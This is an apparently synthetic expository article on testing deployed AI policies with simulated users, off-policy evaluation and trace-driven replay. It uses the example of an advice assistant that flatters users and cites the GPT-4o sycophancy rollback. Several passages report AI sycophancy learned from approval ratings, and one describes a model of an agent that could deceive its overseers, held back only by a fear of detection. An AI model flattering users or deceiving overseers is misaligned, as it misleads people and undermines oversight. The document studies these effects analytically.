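# Testing deployed AI policies with simulated users and sandboxed replay

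## Why a deployed policy's own records can hide its mistakes

Simulated users and sandboxed replay let developers estimate how an AI system would perform if it behaved differently, without trying the new behaviour on real people. A simulated user is a program that stands in for a person and reacts to what the system does. Replay means running a system again on recorded situations while holding part of the record fixed, usually in a sandbox, a sealed copy of an environment where actions do not affect real people or systems. Even a system that has served millions of people may need such tests, because its records cover only what it actually did.

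A system's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. Programmers can write this rule by hand, but a chatbot's policy comes from training and consists of how the trained network tends to reply to each message. The deployed policy is the one now used with real people, and a candidate policy is an alternative whose results someone wants to predict. Logged data is the record of the situations the deployed policy was used in, the actions it took and the reactions that followed.

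Developers often use those reactions to train the policy. OpenAI explained in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it trains its models partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. This kind of training mostly happens in rounds, in which developers train a model, release it in a fixed form, collect data and train a successor. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes a tighter loop, in which each improved model is redeployed and collects the data for its own next round of training. Either way, the deployed policy determines which experiences reach the training data.

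Each record also holds a single action, because a user who asks for help sees one answer and reacts to it. In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that learn under this restriction, since developers cannot expect users to grade several attempts at the same task. They found an "exploration bottleneck", in which one graded attempt may leave better behaviour untried.

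### An advice assistant that always agrees

In an invented example, an assistant advises people who arrive with a mistaken plan, such as paying off a low-interest loan before a high-interest one. It can agree with the plan or correct it. The deployed policy always agrees, and 70% of users approve. The example has two versions, which differ in what would happen if the assistant corrected users.

In case one, the assistant estimates that 40% of users would approve of a correction, but the real figure is 75%. Economists would call the 40% a belief, which here means only the number used to make the choice. Since 70% approve of agreement, agreeing looks far better under this estimate, even though correcting would have an approval rate five percentage points higher.

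In case two, 55% of users would approve of a correction, so agreeing really does earn more approval. But 80% of corrected users would end up better off, compared with 30% of users whose plan the assistant endorsed.

| | If the assistant agrees | If the assistant corrects |
|---|---|---|
| Case one: users who approve | 70% | 75% (the assistant's estimate is 40%) |
| Case two: users who approve | 70% | 55% |
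| Case two: users who end up better off | 30% | 80% |

More data of the same kind does not help in case one. After a thousand conversations, the log contains about 700 approvals, and the estimated approval rate for agreeing has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. After a million conversations, the standard error is below 0.05 points. Every entry in the log is accurate, but none records a correction, so the 40% estimate for correcting does not change.

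Logging many corrections would not fix the mistake in case two. The log would show 55% approval for correcting users and 70% for agreeing with them, so the policy would keep agreeing, with better evidence for doing so than before. Of every 100 users it agrees with, 70 approve but only 30 benefit, so at least 40 approve without benefiting. An approval log cannot distinguish these users from the rest. Finding out how users react to corrections would address the untested belief in case one, but case two relies on the wrong measure, so fixing it requires finding out what happened to the users afterward.

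Something close to case two happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when an update to its model GPT-4o made ChatGPT markedly sycophantic, that is, inclined to flatter and agree at the expense of the truth. OpenAI withdrew the update and wrote in its account that the update had added a reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It also said it tests promising models on a small number of users and compares thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The company therefore did try the alternative on real people, but the test relied partly on the same kind of approval as the training, so a shift towards pleasing replies could look like an improvement. The thumbs data are only one possible cause, since OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the problem. The company also wrote, in a passage that Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes, that the changes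 "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept sycophancy in check.

### Self-confirming equilibrium

Case one is an example of a self-confirming equilibrium, which Levine and Fudenberg (1993) defined in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* for games between several players. In this state, each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs about how the others play, and those beliefs are correct about everything that actually happens (the path of play). Nash equilibrium, the standard concept of game theory, also requires correct beliefs about what would follow the moves that nobody makes. Pierpaolo Battigalli had independently introduced self-confirming equilibrium in 1987 under the name conjectural equilibrium, as Formenti (2026) notes in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*.

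If users are treated as the other players, the assistant meets both conditions. Agreeing is the best response to its beliefs, and its belief about what happens when it agrees matches the log. Its belief about what happens when it corrects users is wrong, but it never corrects them, so the log contains no evidence of the error. For the same reason, the log can't reveal errors in its beliefs about the later effects of a correction, such as whether a corrected user would come back the following week.

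The errors most likely to survive in a deployed policy are underestimates of actions it does not take. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, compared two kinds of mistaken government. The economist Robert Lucas had warned that a statistical relation measured under one policy may break down when the policy changes. A government that overrates a new policy for this reason adopts it, sees the poor results and can then drop it, whereas a government that underrates a new policy never adopts it and so never gets the data that would correct the mistake. The advice assistant is like the second government. If it had estimated 90% approval for corrections, it would have started correcting people and soon discovered that the true rate was 75%.

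Fudenberg and Levine quantify this with a two-armed bandit, a repeated choice between an option of known value and an option of unknown value. They set the known option at 0 and let the unknown one return +1 or −1. In one simulation, the learner initially expected −0.5 from an option truly worth +0.5, with only as much confidence as four observations would give. They measured the share of time the learner spent on the better option, giving later periods less weight. That share was zero whether the learner valued each period at half or at nine tenths of the one before. When the initial error was milder (an expected −0.2 against a true +0.2), the less patient learner still scored zero and the more patient one scored 0.506. Patience matters because the benefit of a trial comes later, through what the learner finds out. A policy that aims only at approval in the present conversation gives that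 later benefit no weight.

People also lose money because of beliefs they haven't tested. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Fudenberg and Levine report that responders knowingly gave up money by refusing ungenerous splits, but proposers lost three to five times as much by making offers that they could have learned were inferior only by trying others.

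A real chatbot's replies vary at random, unlike the invented assistant's, and this variation might be expected to produce some evidence. Fudenberg and Levine make a similar point about firms, which adjust their prices so often that they are unlikely to stay stuck on a bad one. Small variations help when they lead gradually towards the better action. They don't help when a chatbot only varies how warmly it endorses a bad plan, because every reply still endorses it.

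Data from rare deviations from a policy can also mislead. In one of their examples, two countries grant monopolies to foreign investors. When only one country stops, the investor moves everything to the other, and welfare in the first falls to zero. If both had stopped, the investor would have stayed in both, and average welfare per country would have risen from 3.3 to 4. The data from the lone deviation are accurate, but they wrongly suggest that the countries should keep granting monopolies. Similarly, users might be annoyed by a single correction from an assistant that otherwise always agrees with them, even if they would take the same correction well from an assistant known for being frank.

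### Berk-Nash equilibrium

In case one, the assistant can hold the right belief, and a modest number of trials would lead it there. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) covers a harder situation, in which the truth is not among the possibilities the agent can consider. The agent has a set of models, each of which predicts the consequences of every action, and the set is misspecified if no model in it matches reality. A strategy is a Berk-Nash equilibrium when it is optimal given the agent's belief and that belief puts all its weight on the models in the set that fit best.

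"Best" has an exact meaning. For a single agent choosing among actions x, the misfit of a model θ is

K(θ) = Σ σ(x) · D(x, θ)

where σ(x) is the share of the time the agent takes action x, and D(x, θ) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the probabilities that θ predicts for action x lie from the real ones. The agent settles on the θ with the smallest K. An action it never takes has σ(x) = 0 and drops out of the sum, so the agent may hold any belief about that action that its set of models allows. When the set does contain the truth, a Berk-Nash equilibrium is also a self-confirming equilibrium. If, in addition, the observed data settle what each action would lead to, including the untried ones, it is a Nash equilibrium.

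In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a seller keeps making a mistake despite having experience with both of its options. The seller can charge 2 or 10. Customers buy 34 units on average at a price of 2 and 2 units at a price of 10, so the low price brings in 68 and the high price 20. The seller assumes that demand follows a straight line, a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The line that fits both prices is 42 − 4 × price, which lies outside those limits. In the only equilibrium, the seller charges 2 in 35 out of 36 periods and 10 in the other, and believes that a is 40 and b is 10/3. Under that belief both prices earn about 66.7, so the seller has no reason to give up the high one.

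This seller keeps trying both prices forever. At one price it expects to sell 33.3 units and sells 34, and at the other it expects 6.7 and sells 2. It keeps its belief despite these errors because every other line within the limits fits the whole record worse. Experimentation frees an agent from a self-confirming equilibrium if the agent can represent what it finds, but this seller cannot, because no line within the limits matches the sales at both prices.

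### When flattery is stable

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, applied Berk-Nash reasoning to AI systems that learn from approval. In their model of sycophancy, the agent aims only for approval and, like the advice assistant, can either agree or honestly correct. It assumes that users approve with probability θ if it agrees and 1 − θ if it corrects, so it cannot represent users who tend to like both.

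Write A for the real approval rate of agreeing, C for that of correcting, and s for the share of conversations in which the agent agrees. The best-fitting value is then

θ = s × A + (1 − s) × (1 − C)

and the agent agrees whenever θ exceeds one half. With correct beliefs, honesty is the only stable outcome whenever C is greater than A. With the one-number model, it is the only stable outcome only if C is above 50% and A is below 50%. It is not enough for users to prefer honesty. A majority of them must also withhold approval from flattery. If both rates exceed 50%, either behaviour can settle in and sustain itself. If both fall below 50%, neither can, and the agent swings between them.

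In case one, the approval rates are 70% for agreeing and 75% for correcting, so an agent with accurate beliefs would correct. The one-number agent can settle on either behaviour. If it starts by always agreeing, it stays there, because its θ is 0.70, which implies that only 30% of users would approve of a correction. If its developers force it to correct in a fifth of all conversations, the formula gives θ = 0.61. The agent then expects 39% approval for corrections, even though users approved of 75% of the corrections in its own log. It would have to correct in more than four out of nine conversations before its best-fitting model predicted higher approval for correcting than for agreeing. An assistant that kept a separate estimate for each action would learn that correcting gets more approval from far fewer trials.

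In case two, with rates of 70% and 55%, correct beliefs make matters worse. Agreeing becomes the only stable outcome, whereas the one-number agent could have settled on honesty by accident. Knowing more accurately what users approve of helps a policy get their approval, which is the wrong aim in case two.

These theorems are about a deliberately small model. They assume that the environment does not change, that the agent's beliefs settle on the models that best fit its own experience, and that the agent picks the best action given those beliefs. The 50% threshold comes from assuming that the two approval rates add up to one, and it would be different under a different simplification. The theorems don't establish whether a network trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings represents its users with anything like a single number, which is an empirical question.

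Xu and colleagues also tested models from six families, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2. They ran each model for 50 rounds at every point on a ten-by-ten grid of approval rates, with its ten most recent results in the prompt. The models behaved honestly where the theory makes honesty the only stable outcome. They often got stuck agreeing where both rates were high, and they switched back and forth most where both were low. The match with the theory is suggestive, but the approvals came from a synthetic environment and the models' weights never changed. The experiments are also weak evidence that the models hold the particular mistaken belief the theory describes, because a simple rule of repeating whatever just worked and switching after a failure would produce a broadly similar pattern.

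An untested belief can also sustain good behaviour. In a second model, Xu and colleagues considered an agent that can deceive its overseers but risks detection. An agent that never deceives learns nothing about that risk, so an exaggerated fear of detection can persist indefinitely, as can unfounded confidence. The researchers call the resulting good behaviour brittle because it depends on which of the two beliefs the agent happens to hold.

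### Trying the alternative artificially

The direct way to resolve case one is to correct some real users and observe what happens. But the people in the trial may get worse advice than they would have otherwise, and some actions are too dangerous to try on anyone. A developer can instead use a counterfactual probe, which is a test that estimates what would have happened under a different action, policy or population of users. For the advice assistant, a developer could take a recorded conversation up to the point where the user has laid out the plan, replace the assistant's agreement with a correction, and use a user simulator to generate the reaction.

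A result in game theory supports seeking this extra information. Formenti proves that more informative feedback shrinks the set of behaviours that can persist in a version of self-confirming equilibrium where players distrust their own models. A probe tries to produce such feedback about actions the deployed policy does not take.

Researchers already build training methods on the same idea. Tan and colleagues restart an agent from isolated snapshots of a task, let it make further attempts, and have it grade those attempts itself, using the user's one real reaction as a reference point. They also analyze when the benefit of the extra attempts outweighs the errors in the agent's grading. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes training a small assistant in conversation with simulated users before any real user interacts with it. Every version trained this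 way improved on the assistant it started from.

A probe estimates an observation that is missing from the log. Logged data alone can supply that estimate only where there is overlap, meaning that the deployed policy sometimes took the candidate's actions in the same kinds of situation. The advice assistant never corrected anyone, so its log doesn't show how users respond to correction. A simulator fitted to that log would have the same gap and could easily return the mistaken 40%. In case two, even a simulator that predicted approval perfectly would score agreeing higher, so the probe has to estimate whether users end up better off.

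## Counterfactual questions and what logged data can answer

The question "What would have happened if the advice assistant had corrected people?" could mean three things. The single-case question is about one user, such as someone who was told that a bad plan was fine and gave the reply a thumbs-down. The policy question is about the average approval rate if another policy had handled every conversation. The population question is about how the existing policy would do with different people, for instance in a country where the assistant has not launched. These questions need different evidence, and a log can be enough to answer one but not the others.

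Some notation makes the differences exact. Let x be a situation, a an action and r the reaction, which is 1 if the user approves and 0 if not. The deployed policy takes action a in situation x with probability π₀(a|x), and the candidate policy does so with probability π(a|x). The average reaction to action a in situation x is μ(x, a). Situations of type x make up a share p(x) of the log and a share q(x) of some other population. Lastly, R(a) is the reaction that one particular person would have to action a, whether or not the system takes it. The three quantities are then:

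- Single case: P(R(a′) = 1 | x, a, r), the probability that this user would have approved of a different action a′, given what actually happened.
- Policy: V(π) = Σₓ p(x) Σₐ π(a|x) μ(x, a), the average reaction if the candidate policy had handled the same mix of situations.
- Population: V′(π₀) = Σₓ q(x) Σₐ π₀(a|x) μ(x, a), the average reaction if the deployed policy had met a different mix of people.

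### One user and a different reply

The standard tool for the single-case question is a structural causal model. As Oberst and Sontag (2019) define it in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, such a model computes each variable from its direct causes and a hidden random input. For the advice assistant, one equation is enough: r = f(a, u), where u covers everything about the user that the log leaves out, such as mood or patience. A counterfactual then takes three steps, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl named abduction, action and prediction:

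1. Infer the hidden conditions. Use the recorded reaction to work out which values of u are still possible, and how likely each is.
2. Change the action. Replace the recorded reply with the alternative, and leave u alone.
3. Predict. Run the equation with the new action and the inferred values of u.

Suppose that 70% of users approve of agreement and 75% approve of correction, as in case one, and that each user has a number u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In both models, a user approves of agreement if u is below 0.70. The user approves of correction if u is below 0.75 in model A, or if u is above 0.25 in model B. Both models reproduce the two approval rates exactly.

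If a user disapproved when the assistant agreed, step one puts u between 0.70 and 1 in both models. When the agreement is replaced with a correction, model A predicts approval only if u is below 0.75, which is one sixth of that range, so the probability of approval is about 17%. Model B predicts approval with certainty.

Data on single replies cannot settle which model is right, however much is collected, because each user reacts to only one reply and the models differ only in how a user's reactions to the two replies are related. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) derives the narrowest range that exact knowledge of both approval rates can give. For this user, the range runs from (0.75 − 0.70) / 0.30, or 17%, to 100%, and models A and B give the two extremes. *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (2026) notes that recording more about each user beforehand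 can narrow this range. To get a single number, analysts often assume monotonicity, which here means that nobody who approves of agreement would object to a correction. That assumption gives 17%, but it is hard to believe when some of the assistant's users like flattery. Oberst and Sontag point out that data cannot test assumptions of this kind.

The policy question avoids the problem because it depends only on average reactions, which a randomised experiment can measure. The single-case question depends on a pair of reactions that nobody ever observes together. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) explains that the same procedure without the first of its three steps gives the effect of an intervention on people in general. Models A and B then both predict that 75% of users would approve of a correction.

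When a probe inserts a correction into a recorded conversation, the simulated user's reaction estimates how users in that situation would generally react. It estimates how the recorded user would have reacted only if the simulator also takes account of that user's actual reaction. Single-case estimates can still be useful for choosing which records to inspect. Oberst and Sontag used them in a simulated sepsis ward to pick out the patients whose outcomes a learned treatment policy would supposedly have changed most, so that doctors could check whether the prediction was believable.

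### Reweighting the log

Estimating V(π) from data that another policy collected is known as off-policy evaluation. The most direct method is importance weighting, which takes one line of algebra. Multiply and divide each term of V(π) by π₀(a|x):

V(π) = Σₓ p(x) Σₐ π₀(a|x) · [π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)] · μ(x, a)

The deployed policy produces situations and actions with exactly the probabilities p(x) and π₀(a|x), so the right-hand side is an average over its own log, with each reaction multiplied by the ratio in brackets. For n logged cases the estimate is

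V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ, where wᵢ = π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ|xᵢ)

If the candidate would take an action five times as often as the deployed policy did, each record of that action counts five times. The formula requires the probabilities with which the deployed policy chose its actions, but not a model of how users behave. The deployed policy's choices also must not depend on anything relevant that x leaves out.

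The founding large-scale application was the advertising system of Microsoft's Bing search engine, described in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012). The paper models the system as a chain of equations running from the user's intention through the query, the eligible ads and their scores to the clicks and revenue. Microsoft's engineers knew the equations that chose the ads because they had designed them, but they did not know the equation that determined whether users clicked. Importance weighting does not require that equation, because every equation that stays the same under both policies cancels out of the ratio.

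The team had already found that overall click rates in ordinary logs can be misleading about whether a strong top ad helps the ad below it. Over three hours of traffic, users clicked the second ad on 7.5% of pages where the engine predicted many clicks on the top ad and 6.2% of pages where it predicted few, which suggests that a strong top ad helps. But when the researchers split the pages by how promising the second ad was, the relation reversed in both groups (4.8% against 5.1% in one, and 15.6% against 18.1% in the other, respectively). The overall difference probably arose because people who are shopping click more on every ad, and the engine's estimates partly reflect who is shopping.

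Bottou and colleagues therefore added randomness deliberately. An ad must reach a minimum score, called a reserve, to appear in the prominent position above the search results. For each page in the experiment, the system multiplied the reserves by a random number that averaged 1 and fell between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases. After five weeks and 22 million pages, the team reweighted the records to estimate what the number of ads, clicks and revenue per page would have been if all reserves had been higher or lower. The estimates closely matched results from a separate slice of live traffic with reserves about 18% lower. The randomness slightly raised the number of prominent ads and had no significant effect on clicks or revenue.

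The team asked what would have happened "without incurring user or advertiser reactions", so the match doesn't show what a permanent change would do. If the new reserves stayed in place, advertisers might change their bids and users might learn to ignore ads. Rare corrections by the advice assistant could similarly mislead, because users might respond differently if corrections became common.

### Keeping only the matching events

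A simpler method needs no explicit weights. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) used it in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* to test ways of choosing the featured story on Yahoo!'s front page. For some visitors, Yahoo! picked the story at random from the roughly 20 available. The evaluator goes through the log of these visits one at a time and checks which story the candidate policy would have shown. If the visitor saw that story, the evaluator keeps the event, records whether the visitor clicked, and lets the candidate learn from it. Otherwise, it discards the event without updating the candidate.

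With K equally likely stories, the evaluator keeps each event with probability 1/K, whatever the visitor is like, so the kept events have the same distribution as live traffic under the candidate. Li and colleagues proved that every possible history is exactly as likely in the evaluator as in real use, provided that visits are independent draws from an unchanging population. The proof covers candidates that learn as they go, which are harder to handle with a fixed set of weights. However, the evaluator discards much of the data: with 20 stories, it discards 19 out of 20 events on average.

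The researchers compared the method with live results from the same ten days in November 2009, using about 40 million logged events. The offline click rates were very close to the live ones, both for individual stories and for the whole policy on each day, but only after the researchers counted a visitor's repeated views of a story as one, because people tire of a story they keep seeing. The test was less strict for learning algorithms because unrecorded business rules, such as forcing a story to appear at a set time, shifted the live rates. The researchers instead checked whether the ratio of offline to live results was similar across algorithms. It mostly was, which supports using the method to compare candidates more than to predict exact click rates.

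Li and colleagues presented their method as an alternative to simulators, whose modelling errors they considered almost unavoidable. The method works without a model of why people click, but it needs logs in which each story was shown to real visitors at random.

### The advice assistant with and without trials

Suppose the advice assistant corrects users at random in 2% of 10,000 conversations, and 150 of the 200 corrected users approve. The candidate policy always corrects, so each logged correction gets a weight of 1/0.02 = 50 and each agreement gets a weight of zero. The weighted estimate of the policy's approval rate is 50 × 150 / 10,000 = 0.75. The rejection method keeps only the 200 corrections and takes their average approval, which is also 150/200 = 0.75.

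The plain average has a standard error of about 0.03, compared with about 0.06 for the weighted estimate. The weighted estimate is noisier because it also depends on how many corrections the random choice happened to produce. With 220 corrections and 165 approvals, it would rise to 0.825, although the approval rate among corrected users would still be 0.75. The self-normalised version divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n, which removes this source of noise and in this example gives the plain average.

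Both estimates rule out the assistant's original prediction that only 40% of users would approve of a correction. But the gap between 75% and 70% is less than two standard errors, so neither estimate firmly shows that correcting is better than agreeing.

If the assistant never corrects anyone, the sum contains no corrections. The weighted estimate is then zero, as *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) notes for any log that holds only actions the candidate would never take. The self-normalised estimate is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Neither estimate provides any information about corrections, and the true approval rate could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

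### Overlap, and what is left without it

The missing ingredient is overlap, which Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, call full support and define as follows:

π₀(a|x) > 0 for every situation x and action a where π(a|x) > 0

When this condition fails, importance weighting silently counts the reward from untried actions as zero. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the resulting bias equals everything those actions contribute to the policy's expected reward. In one of their examples, rewards run from −1 to 0, so zero is the best possible score. A policy with a true value of −0.7 can receive a higher estimate than one with a true value of −0.1 if at least 60% of its choices never appear in the log, even if the log is infinitely large.

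A system at Microsoft's cloud service Azure shows the same effect in a milder form. When a machine stops responding, the system waits between 1 and 10 minutes for it to recover before rebooting it. If a policy never waits longer than 3 minutes, its logs can't show whether a machine that was still down would have recovered by the fourth. In *SAYER*, Lécuyer, Kim and colleagues (2021) used this kind of partial feedback to estimate a new policy's performance. The estimate was 9% off, and more data did not improve it. A 10-minute wait, however, also shows what would have happened with every shorter wait, which is partly why Azure used the full 10 minutes for 35% of its decisions. By contrast, agreeing with a user doesn't show how they would have reacted to a correction.

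When overlap fails for only some kinds of conversation, a range can replace the single estimate. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) splits V(π) into a part that can be estimated from the log and a part that can't, then bounds the second. Suppose the assistant chooses at random whether to make a correction on money questions (80% of conversations) but never makes one on health questions (the other 20%). If 75% of the money corrections are approved, the overall approval rate for always correcting would be between 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60 and 0.60 + 0.20 = 0.80. For health questions, this range assumes only that approval lies between 0 and 1.

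Khan and colleagues get a narrower range from a stronger assumption, which limits how fast average reactions can change between similar situations. If approval of corrections on health questions can differ from the money figure by at most 10 percentage points, the range shrinks to between 0.73 and 0.77. A developer can vary the limit to see how much the conclusion depends on it. If the assistant has never corrected anyone, however, there are no observed reactions to corrections to extrapolate from, and the range stays at 0 to 1.

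Actions that the deployed policy rarely took cause a similar problem, because a few records with enormous weights can dominate the estimate. Bottou and colleagues discarded records whose weights exceeded a cap and calculated the most that the discarded region could contribute. This gives two measures of uncertainty, one that shrinks as the log grows and one that shrinks only if the deployed policy tries a wider range of actions. A developer can compare them to decide whether to wait for more data or change how the system collects it.

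If the assistant never corrects anyone, a simulator fitted to its log could return either 0.75 or 0.40 for corrections, since both fit the log equally well. Choosing between them requires an assumption, such as that people who like agreement dislike being contradicted, or other data, such as records of human financial advisers who do correct their clients. Sachdeva and colleagues consider a version of this remedy that uses predicted rewards for actions missing from the log, and its accuracy for those actions depends on the quality of the predictions. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) replaces weights with a learned simulator in which the candidate can act. That removes the need to calculate ratios, but it can't supply observations of actions that the logged agents never took.

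### The same policy with other people

Reweighting also works for the population question, with the ratio q(x)/p(x) replacing the ratio of action probabilities. Suppose regular users make up 80% of the log and approve of agreement 75% of the time, while newcomers make up 20% and approve 50% of the time. Overall approval is 70%, but it would be 62.5% in a population split evenly between the two groups. *Multiversal Simulacra* (Ekstrand, 2021) describes such resampling as a step between using a dataset unchanged and generating a synthetic one, since it gives the researcher some control while keeping real behaviour.

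This calculation needs its own form of overlap, because reweighting cannot account for a group that is absent from the log. It also assumes that newcomers elsewhere react like those in the log. If people in another country are less used to frank advice, and nothing in the log reflects this, the reweighted figure will be wrong and the error will not be detectable from the log.

Which policy scores better can also depend on the user group. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) analysed 280 rated replies from a health-coaching chatbot that could run code, search the web or send email. Always using a tool had an estimated overall score of 0.304, against 0.044 for never using one. But for users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, always using a tool scored worse on both satisfaction and the more objective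 measures. The pilot had only seven users across four such groups, and the intervals around the two overall scores overlap. The reversal is therefore a reason to report results for each group separately, but it does not establish a general finding about these groups.

### Long interactions

So far each case has contained a single decision. In a conversation of H turns, the candidate would have to match the deployed policy's choice at every turn, so the weight is a product:

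w = [π(a₁|h₁) / π₀(a₁|h₁)] × … × [π(a_H|h_H) / π₀(a_H|h_H)]

where h is the conversation up to that turn. If the advice assistant corrects at random in 2% of turns, two corrections in a row occur in one conversation out of 2,500, or about four times in 10,000 conversations. Three in a row occur once in 125,000. Even an assistant that corrected in half of its turns would produce ten consecutive corrections only once in 1,024 conversations, and that single record would carry a weight of 1,024.

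Guo, Thomas and Brunskill (2017), in *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, proved that the squared error of such estimates can grow in proportion to 2 to the power H, and that self-normalising does not prevent this. They list dialogue systems, with their dozens of responses, among the applications at risk. They shorten the product by treating a block of steps as one action when both policies carry out the block in the same way. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) avoids the product by comparing how often each policy reaches each state. This approach suits free conversation poorly if the state is the full text so far, because two conversations rarely reach the same state. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, describe a general dilemma in which recording more about each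 case makes it more plausible that nothing important is missing, but also makes overlap harder to achieve.

With language models, the problem begins inside a single reply, because the model chooses each word or word fragment in turn. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tried to rank five model configurations on 4,961 real prompts, using logged replies from one of them. Self-normalised weighting put only 38% of pairs in the right order, which is worse than chance. For the configurations that really differed from the logged one, the weights were so uneven that the log was only as informative as a sample less than 1% of its size. For an identical copy of the logged model, the figure was 26% when it should have been 100%, which suggests that the recomputed probabilities were unreliable. Smoothing the weights raised these figures above 80% but left the rankings near chance,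 because the logged model seldom wrote the sort of reply that the others typically would.

The successful method was to generate new replies from each configuration and have a cheap model grade them, with its grades adjusted to match a small sample from a more expensive grader. This ordered 94% of pairs correctly on average. A developer who can run the candidate therefore doesn't need to recover its replies from an old log. But the experiment used GPT-5's quality scores to decide which orderings were correct, and no user reacted to the new replies. A developer can easily generate the advice assistant's correction, but the log doesn't contain any user's response to it.

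## Replaying recorded conditions under a different policy

Besides users' reactions, many logs record conditions that the deployed policy did not influence, such as how many customers wanted a product in a given week. The simplest form of replay holds those conditions fixed and runs a candidate policy against them. A program calculates everything that does depend on the policy, one step at a time.

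Engineers call this trace-driven simulation, and the recorded conditions are the trace. The program calculates the results of new actions rather than looking for them in the log, so the deployed policy need not have acted at random or ever taken the candidate's actions. The method does assume that the program's rules are right for the new actions and that the recorded conditions are exogenous, meaning that they would have been the same whatever the policy had done.

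In symbols, the situation at time t has an exogenous part ξ and an endogenous part y, which depends on earlier actions. The policy picks an action a, and the endogenous part then changes according to a rule P:

yₜ₊₁ ~ P( · | yₜ, aₜ, ξₜ)

Replay copies the recorded conditions ξ from the log and recalculates the result y under a different policy. If ξ includes everything outside the policy that affects y, it serves as the hidden input in a structural causal model, but it doesn't have to be inferred because it was recorded. Replay can then estimate what would have happened in a particular week or session, which reweighting a log cannot do.

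### Ordering stock against recorded demand

Retail is a good setting for replay, because one shop's orders have little effect on how many people want its products. Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts*, describe a simulator that researchers at Amazon use to study policies for ordering stock. It treats demand, prices, ordering costs and suppliers' delivery times (lead times) as exogenous. Stock, open orders and deliveries are endogenous. For each product, the weekly update is:

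- Deliveries: Jₜ = the sum of all earlier orders aₖ whose lead time vₖ equals t − k
- Sales: Sₜ = min(Dₜ, Iₜ₋₁ + Jₜ)
- Stock left over: Iₜ = max(Iₜ₋₁ + Jₜ − Dₜ, 0)

where D is demand and I is the stock at the end of a week. Suppose 10 units are left from last week, an order of 5 arrives and customers want 12. The shop sells 12 and has 3 left. Under a candidate policy that had ordered nothing, it would have sold 10 and had none left, and two units of demand would have gone unmet.

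The simulator replays unconstrained demand, which is what customers would have bought if the product had always been in stock. Recorded sales would be misleading because they depend on the old ordering policy whenever a product runs out. If the shop in the example really had ordered nothing, its log would show sales of 10. A replay that treated those sales as demand would predict that ordering 5 more units leads to 10 sales and 5 left over, when the right answer is 12 sales and 3 left over.

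Warehouses can take in only so much stock at once, so the system can add a cost to each incoming unit, which makes the ordering policy order less. Planners need to forecast how total deliveries will respond to that cost, but before a new policy launches, all the real data come from earlier policies. The researchers therefore used the simulator to replay past demand, prices and lead times under the new policy with many different costs, and trained a forecasting model on the results.

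They then checked the forecasts against two real deployments. Study 1 was a year-long randomised deployment covering about 20,000 products, and Study 2 was a later three-month deployment of a different policy, covering about 100,000 products. The table gives the average percentage error in their forecasts of total deliveries and in forecasts from the same type of model trained on real data from earlier policies.

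| Weeks ahead | Study 1, trained on replay | Study 1, trained on earlier policies' data | Study 2, trained on replay | Study 2, trained on earlier policies' data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3% | 15.0% | 12.7% | 25.6% |
| 2 | 11.7% | 14.8% | 15.3% | 27.8% |
| 3 | 13.2% | 15.2% | 9.4% | 28.1% |
| 4–10 | 14.8% | 16.0% | 11.5% | 25.2% |

The replayed data gave lower errors throughout. In Study 1, the gains were small and the confidence intervals overlapped. In Study 2, errors fell by about half or more at nearly every horizon. Wang and colleagues suggest that the new policy in Study 2 differed more from earlier practice, which would make the old data less useful. Once real results arrived, a simple linear correction reduced some errors further, by up to 2.5 percentage points.

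The simulator was less accurate than these forecasts might suggest. To test it directly, the researchers restarted it each week from the real stock and open orders and gave it the actual demand, prices and lead times. Its predictions of total deliveries were still off by 13.2% in Study 1 and 11.8% in Study 2. Because these inputs were real, the errors came from the simulator's model of everything else.

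For individual products, simulated sales explained 92% of the variation in real sales, but simulated orders explained only 24% of the variation in real orders. The stock equations were not the main source of error, because they closely reproduced real stock levels when the team fed in real orders, deliveries and sales. One possible explanation is that the simulator leaves out practical constraints that change orders after the policy issues them. Errors also build up over time. The simulator explained 47% of the variation in deliveries when it restarted each week, but only 12% when it ran continuously.

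Study 1 assigned products to the new or the old policy at random, which also allowed a direct test of exogeneity. If ordering has no effect on a variable, its average should be the same in both groups, apart from chance. This was true of prices and ordering costs. Demand and lead times differed by small but statistically significant amounts, so the assumption holds only approximately for them. The researchers do not give a reason, but a product that is seldom out of stock could attract more customers, and larger orders could take suppliers longer to fill.

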